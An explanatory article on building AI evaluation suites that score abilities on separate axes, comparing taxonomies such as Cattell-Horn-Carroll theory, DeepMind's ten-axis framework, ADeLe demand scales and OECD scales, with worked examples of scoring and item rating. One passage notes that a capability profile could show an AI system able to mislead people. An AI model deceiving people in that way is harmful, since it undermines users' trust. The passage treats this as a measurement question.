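# How to build an AI evaluation suite that measures general ability on separate axes and tests the long tail

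## What is a multi-axis evaluation suite, and why not report one score?

A multi-axis evaluation suite is a fixed set of tests that measures several of an AI system's abilities and gives a separate score for each. The more common practice is to publish a single overall score, usually the percentage of questions the system answered correctly.

An item is a question or task together with a rule for scoring the answer. For example, "What is 17 × 24?" becomes an item when the tester adds the rule that 408 earns one point and any other answer earns none. A benchmark is a collection of items that testers give to many systems under the same rules to compare them. An axis is one ability that the suite scores separately, such as working memory or quantitative reasoning. A system's profile is the list of its scores on all the axes, and its composite score is one number computed from those scores by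 a stated rule. If a suite has four axes and the rule is to take the mean, a system with the profile 90, 85, 80 and 25 has a composite score of 70. A suite is fixed when its designers keep the axes, items, scoring and test conditions the same so that they can compare systems tested in different years.

People are interested in profiles because current systems have uneven abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes their capabilities as "jagged" (strong on some hard tasks, weak on some easier ones) and gives this as one reason general-purpose AI is difficult to measure and predict. It adds that the field has no widely accepted taxonomy of capabilities, so policymakers have to piece together an overall view from an assortment of benchmarks.

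### The parts of a suite

Designing a suite starts with deciding its purpose, because a suite for tracking progress over several years will contain different items from one for choosing an office assistant. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a draft guide that the US standards agency released in January 2026, also has evaluators define their objectives and select benchmarks first, then run the tests, and then analyse and report the results.

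Once the purpose is settled, the designer chooses the axes. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with people, proposes ten. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches the full range of human abilities.) Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the eight.

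Burnell and colleagues want the tasks for each axis to isolate one ability and to be kept private, since a system that saw the answers in training may succeed without the ability. They also ask for an independent check of tasks and results, a range of difficulty, and a mix of formats, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

Test conditions cover everything around the item: the instructions, any worked examples, the form of the answer and access to tools. The designer also has to decide whether to test the model alone or the whole system. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because people will use it in that form. They admit that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. If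 the suite compares systems with people, both must do the same tasks under the same conditions.

Scoring turns marks on items into a score for each axis. The simplest method is to average the marks, but a statistical model of item difficulty can be used instead. Raw scores from different tests rarely share a scale, so most suites convert them to a common one. Burnell and colleagues use the percentage of a human sample that the system outperforms. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) instead maps every result to a band from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent).

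Weights matter only if the designer wants a composite score, but they can then change how models rank. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a platform that combines several tests of how AI models affect people, ranked some models differently when every component benchmark had equal weight. The model Terra scored slightly higher than the model Luna on the positive criteria, but leaving out either of two components reversed their order.

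The last step is to report the results. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* reports eight dimensions separately because strong results on capability tests could dominate an average and hide weak safety. It gives every score a confidence interval, a range that expresses the score's statistical uncertainty, and reports no score for a benchmark with too much contamination (test items that had leaked into training data). Burnell and colleagues also call for uncertainty estimates, but in March 2026 their evaluation was still a plan. The profiles they published were of hypothetical systems, and they found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

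### Performance and ability

Performance is a success rate on one particular set of items, while ability is a property of the system that should carry over to other items. Systems with different abilities can easily get the same score on a test. Suppose a test contains 80 additions and 20 long multiplications. System A gets every addition right and every multiplication wrong, while system B gets 80% of each kind right. Both score 80%. If their success rates on each kind stay the same, A scores 50% and B still scores 80% on a second test with 50 of each.

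| | Additions correct | Multiplications correct | First test (80 + 20) | Second test (50 + 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| System B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

System A did not change between the tests. It could add but not multiply in both, and its score fell by 30 points because the mix of items changed.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, make the same criticism of a real score. The model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 79.8% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They point out that nobody can use this average to make an informed estimate of the model's success on a particular AIME problem, even if they know the problem is very easy or very hard, and that it is a poor guide to performance on other mathematics tests. They propose rating each item's demands and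 each system's abilities on the same scales. In their illustration, a system with levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities meets a task that demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict failure because the task needs level 4 on the second ability and the system has only level 2. Comparing averages would have wrongly suggested success, since the system's mean level is 2.25 and the task's mean demand is 1.25.

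NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of the agency's work on statistical models for evaluation, makes a statistical version of the distinction. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider set of similar questions. If a system always gives the same answers and gets 80 of 100 questions right, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%. If the 100 questions are treated as a random sample, its generalized accuracy is estimated at 80%, with a margin of about 8 points either way. NIST analysed 22 leading language models on three common benchmarks and found that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Even generalized accuracy is not a full measure of ability, because it covers only questions like the ones in the test. System A, for example,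 would get about 80% again on any new test with the same four-to-one mixture.

A score is therefore evidence from which a tester infers an ability. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that every such inference depends on a theory of what being capable means, and that this theory is unstated in most AI evaluations. By default, these evaluations use classical test theory, which treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. In practice, this means averaging over items as though each were equally informative. Jo and Wilson doubt that the error is random for AI systems. Rewording a question or changing its format can shift a model's answers systematically, and averaging over many repeats of the same wording will not remove that shift.

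### What an average can hide

The four-axis system's composite of 70 makes it look moderately good at everything, but it fails three-quarters of the items on one axis. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) tried to measure how often averages hide similar unevenness within ordinary benchmarks. Their metric, HARMONY, measures how evenly a model performs across a benchmark's subdomains.

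The first step is to find the subdomains. For each model, a clustering algorithm puts items together when the model assigns similar probabilities to possible answers. The researchers then compute the model's accuracy aᵢ in each group i. If wᵢ is the group's share of all items, the overall accuracy is μ = Σ wᵢaᵢ. Each group next receives a closeness score that drops quickly as its accuracy moves away from μ:

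Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²)

Here b is a scale set by the typical spread of the group accuracies. Multiplying each Kᵢ by wᵢ and rescaling so that the results add up to 1 gives shares pᵢ, and HARMONY is the entropy of those shares, divided by its largest possible value for k groups:

H = −(1/log k) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The result lies between 0 and 1. Four equal groups with 70% accuracy in each give exactly 1. Four equal groups at 90%, 90%, 90% and 10% have the same average accuracy but give about 0.79, so near-total failure on a quarter of the items lowers the result by only about a fifth. HARMONY also falls when the groups differ in size. If one group holds 90% of the items and the other 10%, it is about 0.47 even when the model is equally accurate on both. A low value can therefore reflect uneven group sizes in the benchmark as well as uneven accuracy, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues advise using the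 values only for comparison.

They applied the measure to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 openly available models from five families (Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, Phi-3 and OLMo 2). To test whether evenness mattered, they evened out the groups by removing items that were too similar to one another, then recomputed the scores. Accuracy stayed comparatively stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but shifted substantially, and often by a statistically significant amount, on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. They had removed more items from the less even benchmarks, which might have produced this contrast by itself, so they repeated the test with equal cuts to every benchmark and got the same pattern. HARMONY rose with model size in the Gemma and OLMo families but fell in Qwen and Llama, so larger models did not reliably do better on evenness.

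On MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, the Qwen3 models' average HARMONY was 0.854 for college biology and 0.753 for college physics. The models ranked in almost the same order in every biology subdomain. In physics, the 14-billion-parameter model beat the 4-billion one overall, 69.6% to 58.8%, but lost to it in special relativity (57.1% against 71.4%) and electromagnetism (66.7% against 83.3%). These reversals are weak evidence because the two groups contain only about 14 and 6 questions, and the smaller model led by two questions and one. The variation within the smaller model's own results is stronger evidence. Its 58.8% combines a perfect score on 12 solid-state questions with about 2 out of 17 on a group labelled "physics phenomena and applications". Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide, although clustering the questions by the model's own answer probabilities may have widened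 it.

HARMONY is also a single number. It can indicate that an average may be unrepresentative, but finding the weak spot still requires the separate scores. Uzunoğlu and colleagues add that a high value does not rule out contamination or narrow coverage.

Rare cases are harder to evaluate because they have almost no weight in an average score. If one patient in a thousand has a disease, a program that calls everybody healthy is 99.9% accurate but misses every sick patient. Testing them requires a long-tail probe, a set of items drawn deliberately from rare cases and scored separately.

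### The case for one number

A single score is still useful, and it is more precise than separate scores from the same items. If a system gets 80% of 1,000 items right, the margin of error is about 2.5 points. Dividing the same items equally among ten axes raises the margin on each to about 8 points, so many of the differences between axes may be noise. Getting every axis down to 2.5 points would take 10,000 items. NIST's draft guide recommends automated benchmarks particularly where time, expertise or resources are short, and writing that many items would be a serious burden for organisations in that position.

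A single score is also easier to track over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models and benchmarks on a common scale, but acknowledges that the meaning of a capability score of 3 is unclear. Many uses don't require an intuitive interpretation of each score. For example, researchers can use the differences between scores to estimate how fast algorithms are improving.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, used the Epoch Capabilities Index to define the frontier, meaning the most capable models available at a given date. The index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. The paper acknowledges that any such index hides differences between a model's abilities, and Epoch itself warns that specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. This had little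 effect on the audit, because only 11 of the 12,668 models in the main comparison were coding specialists and none was a clinical, legal or educational variant. The main findings also had the same direction on two other single scales, one of them based on people's preferences between pairs of answers. A single score seems to have been enough for a question about the general position of the frontier.

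A single score is much less useful for choosing between two systems with similar totals. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that those with similar averages often differed substantially in balance. An employer would want to know which model is weak at what the job requires. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) matches the abilities in a model's profile to the demands of particular tasks. Its profiles are also incomplete, because the underlying tests are mostly text and measure little long-range planning or tool use. They also describe models working alone, whereas employers increasingly deploy agents whose memory and software make up for some of the model's weaknesses.

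## How are the axes chosen?

Designers can take their axes from a theory of human cognition, from the demands of tasks, or from the work they expect AI systems to do. These approaches overlap, and all of them require a good deal of judgement. Published lists range from nine to eighteen axes, and they differ on matters as basic as whether speed is an ability.

### Starting from a theory of human cognition

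Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory classifies human mental abilities. It is based mainly on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a small number of underlying abilities behind many test scores. Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, mazes and rotating shapes. People who do well at vocabulary also tend to do well at general knowledge, and the same is true of mazes and rotating shapes, but the link between the two pairs is weaker. Factor analysis would explain the scores with one verbal ability and one visual ability. If people with more verbal ability also tend to have more visual ability, a further factor can represent what the two share.

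The theory has three levels that correspond to these steps. The bottom level consists of narrow abilities, such as induction (working out a rule from examples), associative memory and spatial scanning. The middle level groups correlated narrow abilities into broad abilities, such as reasoning or visual processing. The top level is a general factor, which represents the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on the others.

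*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI loosely as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and uses the theory to make that definition measurable. It calls the theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, and notes that almost all major clinical intelligence tests moved towards the theory's design in the late 1990s and 2000s. It also refers readers to psychologists who dispute the theory. Kevin McGrew, one of the paper's co-authors, is among the theory's main developers.

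The designers derive their ten axes from the theory's broad abilities, list narrow abilities under each, and adapt tasks that psychologists use with people. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, consists of deduction, induction, theory of mind (working out what others believe or want), planning and adaptation. For adaptation, they use the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker has to discover an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each card. The designers supplied much of the content themselves, including narrow abilities clearly meant for machines. Memory retrieval includes avoiding hallucinations, auditory processing includes a natural-sounding synthetic voice, and visual processing includes generating short videos.

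Hendrycks and colleagues divide memory into three axes: working memory, long-term storage and long-term retrieval. This makes it easier to notice when one ability is compensating for another, which would be easy to miss with a single memory axis. A model that cannot store anything new can still seem to remember a project if its user pastes all the documents into every conversation. The researchers call such workarounds "capability contortions", and argue that this one fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

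*CDT* (Mo, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to classify what language models can do, but adds classifications by subject domain and type of task.

Burnell and colleagues drew on a wider range of evidence, including experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients. Studies of patients can reveal divisions between abilities that are hard to see in healthy people. Some people with amnesia can still learn new skills but not new facts, so the taxonomy treats skill learning as a separate sub-ability. Scores on the two composite axes, problem solving and social cognition, are harder to interpret. Solving a problem involves understanding it, retrieving relevant knowledge, dividing it into sub-goals, planning and carrying out the plan, so a low score for problem solving doesn't show which step failed. A system that plans badly may also score lower on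 both problem solving and executive functions.

The claim that the ten axes are complete is a hypothesis. The paper expects a system with a significant weakness on any axis to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do, but acknowledges that researchers still have to demonstrate this connection.

In *Multi-Dimensional Assessment for AI Cognition (MAAC)*, Doleh and Chinnam (2026) want to measure how a system thinks as well as what it produces. They reviewed 108 publications, which two coders sorted into provisional categories with good agreement. This produced nine axes, including cognitive load, knowledge transfer and the alignment of process with outcome. The coders' agreement is weak evidence that AI systems have nine separable processes, and the framework has no test results yet. Burnell and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring only what a system can accomplish and leaving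 open how it does so.

### Starting from what tasks demand

Zhou and colleagues start from what each test item demands. Their battery, ADeLe, has 16,108 items from 20 existing benchmarks, each rated by demand level on 18 scales. In one well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look. This item might be rated 4 for mind modelling and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about which As must be Bs might be rated 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for mind modelling.

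Eleven of the scales describe cognitive abilities and five describe areas of knowledge. The other two, volume and atypicality, measure features that make an item harder without requiring more of any one ability. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to complete the item. If a system gets each easy sum right 95% of the time, it will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, although the arithmetic is no harder. Atypicality is how unlikely the item, or something similar, is to have appeared in textbooks or on the internet, where a model could have memorised it. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance of getting the item wrong by guessing, such as 75% for a question with four options. Without these controls, evaluators may mistake a long or unfamiliar item for one that needs better reasoning.

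People familiar with psychology chose what to rate, though the items determine the demand levels. Zhou and colleagues trace the cognitive scales to models of human ability, including Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, and to research on animal cognition and AI. An earlier project had used the same taxonomy to record which abilities were needed for tasks in worker surveys, occupational databases and AI benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues kept the seven broad abilities that apply to language models, left out others such as auditory processing, and split some of the seven into narrower scales.

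### Starting from use

The OECD has published a trial version of nine scales for comparing AI and robots with human skills. Each scale has five levels, which describe typical tasks. The scales are broad because work usually requires several abilities at once. The language scale covers six dimensions, including the number of languages a system handles and its abilities to use knowledge, reason and learn. The social interaction scale covers seven, one of which is having a body.

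A broad axis can hide the differences that a profile is supposed to reveal. In ratings that are now out of date, the OECD placed both ChatGPT-4o and Sony's robot dog, AIBO, at level 2 for social interaction. ChatGPT had strong social memory but no body or sense of identity. AIBO had a body and basic social perception but was worse at solving social problems.

A suite can also take its axes directly from jobs, with separate scores for activities such as scheduling and customer service. The obvious source is O*NET, a database that describes hundreds of occupations. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* points out that O*NET's list of skills emphasises what distinguishes one adult worker from another. This is a problem because employers might have to check an AI system for abilities they take for granted in applicants, such as understanding that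 a box still exists when it is out of sight.

The researchers therefore kept O*NET's work activities but described them in terms of basic cognitive abilities. They asked 410 employees in six areas of work to choose their five most important activities. For each activity, the employees picked five abilities from a list of 18 and divided 100 points among them. The answers converged on a shared core of abilities, which suggests that designers don't need a new set of axes for every occupation. However, all the employees chose from the same list, so the survey could not have revealed an occupation-specific ability that wasn't on it.

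### Where the lists disagree

The table shows where each of the four main lists puts the same abilities.

| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues (10 axes) | Burnell and colleagues (10 axes) | Zhou and colleagues (18 scales) | OECD (9 scales) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | General knowledge | Part of memory | Five scales: natural, applied, formal and social sciences; everyday knowledge | Knowledge, learning and memory |
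| Learning | Part of long-term memory storage | Learning | Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Knowledge, learning and memory |
| Long-term memory | Storage; retrieval | Memory | No scale | Knowledge, learning and memory |
| Working memory | Working memory | Part of executive functions | No scale | No separate scale |
| Reasoning and planning | On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning; executive functions; problem solving | Logical reasoning; spatio-physical reasoning | Problem solving |
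| Mathematics | Mathematical ability | Part of reasoning and problem solving | Quantitative reasoning | Part of problem solving |
| Language | Reading and writing | Part of perception and generation | Verbal comprehension; verbal expression | Language |
| Vision and hearing | Visual processing; auditory processing | Perception | No scale (text only) | Vision |
| Attention | No separate axis | Attention | Attention and scan | No separate scale |
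| Metacognition | No separate axis | Metacognition | Three scales: identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows | Metacognition and critical thinking |
| Social ability | Spread over several axes | Social cognition | Mind modelling and social cognition | Social interaction |
| Creativity | Partly in memory retrieval | Partly in other axes | No scale | Creativity |
| Speed | Speed | Separate metric | No scale | No separate scale |
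| Physical skill | Left out | Motor control, within generation | No scale | Manipulation; robotic intelligence |
| Features that make items harder | No axis | No axis | Volume; atypicality | No scale |

Some of the differences are only in how abilities are grouped. Hendrycks and colleagues put theory of mind under reasoning, and Burnell and colleagues put it under social cognition, but both would test it. The grouping still affects what a reader can learn from the profile. If a model reasons well about everything except other people, a reader may miss that weakness in a reasoning score but would see it in a social cognition score.

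The papers disagree more substantially about speed. Hendrycks and colleagues give it a separate axis, made up of reading speed, reaction time and eight other narrow abilities, following the tradition of testing people. Burnell and colleagues accept that speed is partly cognitive, because a good strategy saves time, but point out that it also depends on hardware and the network. A model could become "faster" just by being moved to better chips. They would instead measure response speed across all the axes. This seems the better choice for AI systems, many of which can trade time for accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that GPT-5 often needs a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode, and a separate axis of simple timed tasks would not show how long the model took on the reasoning tests. Doleh and Chinnam have an axis for processing efficiency, which includes both the delay and the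 number of tokens (chunks of text) a system uses. The token count, at least, does not depend on how fast the chips are.

Zhou and colleagues doubt that either processing speed or working memory is very informative about machines. The results in *A Definition of AGI* only partly support them on working memory. GPT-4 already had full marks for holding and manipulating short pieces of text, so that part of the axis could not show any later improvement. But tests that went beyond text still revealed a weakness. GPT-5 received only a quarter of the marks for visual working memory, which includes keeping track of locations and answering questions about long videos.

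Physical skill is mostly absent. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude movement and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and motors. The OECD includes manipulation and robotics because a comparison with the full range of human work requires them. Burnell and colleagues include control of a robotic body but leave touch and smell for later versions.

The lists also leave out most propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. Burnell and colleagues count deception and persuasion among social skills, so their profile could show that a system can mislead people. Different tests would have to measure its inclination to do so, its willingness to take risks and its alignment with human values.

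### Pruning a list with evidence

Designers can shorten a list of axes once they have data. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* started with 18 abilities, which are different from the 18 in ADeLe. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, independently rated 19,576 benchmark items from 0 to 5 on how much of each ability they required. The correlation between the two models' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.81 for 16 of the abilities. It was at most 0.09 for attention and inhibitory control and for prospective memory (remembering to do something later), and the paper dropped both.

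The measurement failed, but this does not show that the two abilities are unimportant. An assistant needs prospective memory, for example, to call a customer back at three o'clock as promised. The written definitions may have been unclear, the items may have required too little of either ability, or the two models may have been poor judges. Human raters could have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

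The researchers then merged the remaining 16 abilities into eight, because difficult items tend to require many abilities together. If every item that needs a lot of planning also needs a lot of mental flexibility, the results can't show which one a failing system lacks. A clustering algorithm grouped abilities whose demands rose and fell together, with a cut-off equivalent to a correlation of 0.5. The eight groups were information integration and control, language, semantic memory (general facts), episodic memory (particular events), action planning and simulation, instrumental reasoning, social cognition, and object permanence.

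These groups reflect the choice of test items at least as much as the structure of the mind. The researchers note that conceptually different abilities may be grouped together because the same items happen to require both, so different items could produce different groups. Merging abilities also makes it harder to match a model to a job, because every ability in a group gets the group's score and an employer cannot learn that the model is good at one and bad at another. Merging does not fix gaps in the items either. All of them required some language, but 97% required it only at level 1 or 2, which leaves little basis for distinguishing a competent writer from an excellent one.

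Zhou and colleagues tested shorter lists by checking how well they predicted success. For each AI model, they trained a program to predict from an item's demand levels whether the model would answer correctly. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that the program gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item the model got right than to one it got wrong. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. These were the results for GPT-4o on familiar kinds of task:

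| Information given to the program | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 19 dimensions | 0.881 |
| 11 broad dimensions | 0.870 |
| The 6 most useful dimensions | 0.858 |
| Volume, atypicality and unguessability only | 0.809 |

A profile has to explain failures as well as predict them, so its axes shouldn't be chosen by predictive power alone. By that measure, six dimensions would be nearly enough, and three that don't describe cognitive abilities would do surprisingly well. When two abilities occur together throughout a battery, either can replace the other in a prediction, but this fails on a new task that requires only one of them. Mind modelling was the least useful of the 19 dimensions for prediction, but most of the benchmarks in ADeLe don't require it. Dropping it on this evidence would carry that gap in existing tests into the suite permanently.

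### What laboratories' suites leave untested

The tests that AI companies report when they release models have similar gaps. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) examined the 37 benchmarks in the release documents for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It used an existing classification that divides brain functions into three tiers: those that AI has largely mastered, such as understanding language; those with partial progress, such as planning and working memory; and those that AI researchers have rarely explored, including cognitive flexibility, inhibitory control, social reasoning, emotional intelligence, self-reflection and lifelong learning.

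GPT-5.2 assigned each benchmark to the highest tier the benchmark tested, and the researchers repeated the process 50 times to check whether the assignments were stable. Nearly all the benchmarks fell in the middle tier. The two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, which requires cognitive flexibility because a system must discover rules it has never seen, and τ²-bench, which requires social reasoning because a system must cooperate with users in customer support.

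The result follows partly from the method, since a tier of rarely explored functions is likely to have few tests. But labelling each benchmark by its highest tier raises the top tier's count, because a benchmark needs only one rarely explored function to be placed there. The suites are also from 2025, and companies may have added tests since. Still, the finding agrees with the gaps that Burnell and colleagues identified in social cognition, metacognition and learning, and with the shortage of mind-modelling items in ADeLe. A designer who builds axes only from popular benchmarks will probably leave out the same abilities.

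### Do human categories fit machines?

Most of these lists describe people, so they may not suit AI systems. This is a particular problem for factor analysis of human test scores, which identifies abilities that vary together among people. Schooling tends to improve both reading and arithmetic, for example, but training an AI system may not link the same abilities. Machines may also have abilities that are missing from every list of human abilities. Burnell and colleagues think this is certain and give two existing examples, generating images directly and perceiving with LiDAR, which measures distances with lasers. They have already added a category for perceiving text, because language models receive it directly as data while people have to see, hear or touch it.

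Burnell and colleagues mainly reply that the taxonomy describes what a system can accomplish, not how it works internally. Psychologists distinguish short-term from long-term memory because of how the brain works, a distinction that may be irrelevant to a computer. The researchers would therefore measure how much information a system can keep, for how long and how accurately. This is a good answer for abilities that a task requires of any system. An assistant that has to repeat last week's order must retain it somehow, whatever its memory is made of. The answer is a weaker defence of categories such as reaction time, where the same score can have different causes in a person and a machine. It also provides no method for finding abilities that people lack, a task the researchers leave to future versions.

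Zhou and colleagues selected concepts from psychology that they thought would help explain the behaviour of both people and machines, and they treat successful prediction as evidence that they chose well. In one comparison, they used a simple formula to predict success from the gap between a model's abilities and an item's demands. Its average AUROC was 0.757 with the ADeLe scales. It was 0.700 with Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks educational goals from recalling facts to evaluating ideas, and 0.671 with a list of six types of task, such as summarising. On unfamiliar benchmarks, predictors trained on ADeLe's demand levels also did better than ones trained on the wording of the items.

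Human categories are evidently useful for identifying where language models fail. The comparison is weaker evidence on whether they are the best categories, because Bloom's taxonomy and the list of task types are also human inventions, and both are much shorter than ADeLe. The items were also text questions of the kind people set for one another, so they would be unlikely to reveal a distinctively non-human ability. Zhou and colleagues accept that all taxonomies are "culture-laden", partly because people have to be able to understand them.

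### When to keep, merge or drop an axis

Doleh and Chinnam justify their list on the grounds that it has broad coverage, its axes are distinct, and it is short enough for readers to interpret. The evidence from the other projects allows more specific rules.

An axis is worth keeping if the suite's purpose requires it and designers can write items that demand a lot of it and little of similar axes. Zhou and colleagues call two scales conceptually redundant when nobody can write an item that is high on one and low on the other. A high correlation suggests redundancy but doesn't prove it. In ADeLe, only two pairs of scales had correlations above 0.8, and even for those pairs it was possible to write items that separate them. Designers should try to write such items before merging two axes, and should not discard an axis for poor predictive power when the battery barely tests it.

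Merging two axes makes sense when those items are impossible to write, or when the suite cannot include enough of them to score both axes precisely. The designer should then label the merged axis as a composite and keep the original ratings for every item, so that someone can split the axis later.

The designer should drop an axis if competent raters still disagree about its demands after the definitions have been rewritten, or if its score mainly reflects something else, such as hardware speed. Speed can still be reported beside every other score. If the suite's purpose requires a dropped ability, the profile should list it as untested, because readers may otherwise assume it doesn't matter.

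## How can a test item be made to measure one axis?

Almost every test item requires several abilities. Suppose a question reads, "Pens come in packs of six. Priya needs 20 pens and has a voucher for one free pack. How many packs must she pay for?" The answer is 3. A system that answers 4 has probably divided and rounded correctly but overlooked the voucher. If the suite counts this as a failure in mathematics, the profile will show the wrong weakness.

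Mixed demands also make successes hard to interpret. *KLEAR* (2026), a project on evaluating language models in Korean, rated 7,340 questions from three benchmarks for the knowledge they require and for how hard it is to apply that knowledge to the case described. Of these questions, 39.6% required just recall of specialised professional knowledge, and only 12.7% combined specialised knowledge with the highest level of application. A high score on these benchmarks would therefore reflect a system's memory for professional facts more than its professional judgement.

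A designer can write new items that need little besides the target ability, or rate existing items and select the suitable ones.

### DeepMind's requirements for tasks

Burnell and colleagues want each task to target one ability, because a failure on a mixed task doesn't show which ability is missing. They also want tasks kept private to prevent contamination, and a third party to audit both the tasks and the results so that other researchers can trust them. The difficulty should range from tasks that people find easy, some of which are hard for AI systems, to tasks at the limit of human ability. The formats should also vary, for example between multiple choice and open answers, or between single questions and longer exchanges.

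Varying the format of test items can make it harder to target one ability, because every format has demands of its own. An open question requires clear writing, and a multiple-choice question rewards guessing. Using several formats still helps, because no single format's demands then affect every item. It helps less if the items share a demand unrelated to format. For example, if every attention task uses a long text, reading ability will affect the score whatever form the answer takes.

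Burnell and colleagues say that failure to isolate the target ability is one of the main sources of uncertainty in a profile. To judge how serious this problem is, a designer needs to know what solving each item requires.

### Rating what an item demands

Zhou and colleagues' ADeLe battery, which has 16,108 items from 63 benchmark tasks, is the most detailed attempt to find out which abilities an item requires. Each of its 18 scales has a rubric that describes the ability and six levels of it, from 0 (the item doesn't require it) to 5+, with three example items for each level.

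Rating every item on every scale takes 289,944 judgements. Paying people to make them would cost too much, so Zhou and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o. For each judgement, they gave it one rubric and one item and told it to reason step by step before choosing a whole number from 0 to 5.

A demand level comes from the rubric, so a designer can rate a new item before anybody has attempted it, and the rating stays the same when stronger systems appear. Difficulty, as psychologists usually measure it, changes with the group taking the test. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), which uses the ADeLe scales, explains that classical test theory measures an item's easiness by the proportion of people who answer it correctly.

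This is only useful if the ratings are sound. Five people rated a sample of 50 items on each scale, then reached a consensus through the Delphi method, in which experts revise their judgements over several rounds. The researchers measured agreement with the r_WG index, where 1 means identical ratings and 0 means ratings as scattered as random ones. Values above 0.7 are conventionally considered good. According to the supplement to the version that Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, average agreement among the five people was 0.83 before the consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus was 0.86, ranging from 0.75 for knowledge of applied sciences to 0.94 for verbal expression and knowledge of natural sciences.

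These figures mean that the ratings were close, but not necessarily identical. Under the usual formula for the index, two raters who always differed by exactly one level on a six-level scale would still score about 0.83. Agreement is also easier on a scale such as mind modelling, because most items plainly require none of it.

GPT-4o's ratings stayed fairly stable when the researchers shuffled the answer options in 200 multiple-choice questions, with an agreement of 0.92 between the old and new ratings. DeepSeek-V3, another large model, had an agreement of 0.83 with the human consensus, almost as high as GPT-4o's. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B was less dependable, with an agreement of only 0.54 on knowledge of formal sciences such as mathematics.

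The researchers found some items that GPT-4o had rated at least two levels too high, and none that it had rated at least two levels too low. For example, GPT-4o gave a question about the results of fertilisation a 4 for knowledge of applied sciences, but the human consensus was that it required none, presumably because it is basic biology. Errors in this direction would make systems look better than they are, because easy items rated at a high level raise the success rate at that level.

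GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, so its mistakes as a rater might be related to its mistakes as a test-taker. The researchers checked whether it tended to fail the items on which it disagreed with people. The correlation averaged −0.06 across the scales, which they found reassuring, but it ranged from −0.35 for attention to 0.38 for applied sciences. With 50 items per scale, several of these correlations are larger than chance would usually produce. Using a different model as the rater would be a simple precaution.

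### Selecting items on which one demand dominates

Ideally, each item would require only the ability its axis measures. Such items are very rare, because even a simple sum requires reading. Covering every combination of demands isn't practical either, since six levels on 18 scales make about 100 trillion combinations.

Zhou and colleagues compromise by using an item for an axis only if no other demand is higher than the demand on that axis. Three of their examples require level 2 of "identifying relevant information":

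| Item | Identifying relevant information | Highest other demand | Used for this axis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a population | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Question about a Baron Todd | 2 | 3 | No |
| Medical question about a 58-year-old man | 2 | 5 | No |

A system might fail the medical question because it doesn't know enough medicine, so the question is a poor measure of whether the system can identify relevant information. It can still help measure knowledge of applied sciences, where its demand is 5.

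The rule leaves some axes with far more items than others. Knowledge of applied sciences has about 7,000 and mind modelling has about 340, of which only 13 are at level 5.

### From success rates to an ability level

The next step is to calculate the system's success rate at each demand level and fit a falling S-shaped curve to the results. The standard formula for such a curve, called a logistic curve, is:

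P(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(k(d − a)))

Here P(d) is the probability of success on items with demand level d, k is the steepness of the curve, and a is the system's ability, defined as the level at which it succeeds half the time. If k were 1, a system with an ability of 4.3 would succeed on about 79% of items at level 3, 57% at level 4 and 33% at level 5. So a system can fail many items whose demand level is below its ability.

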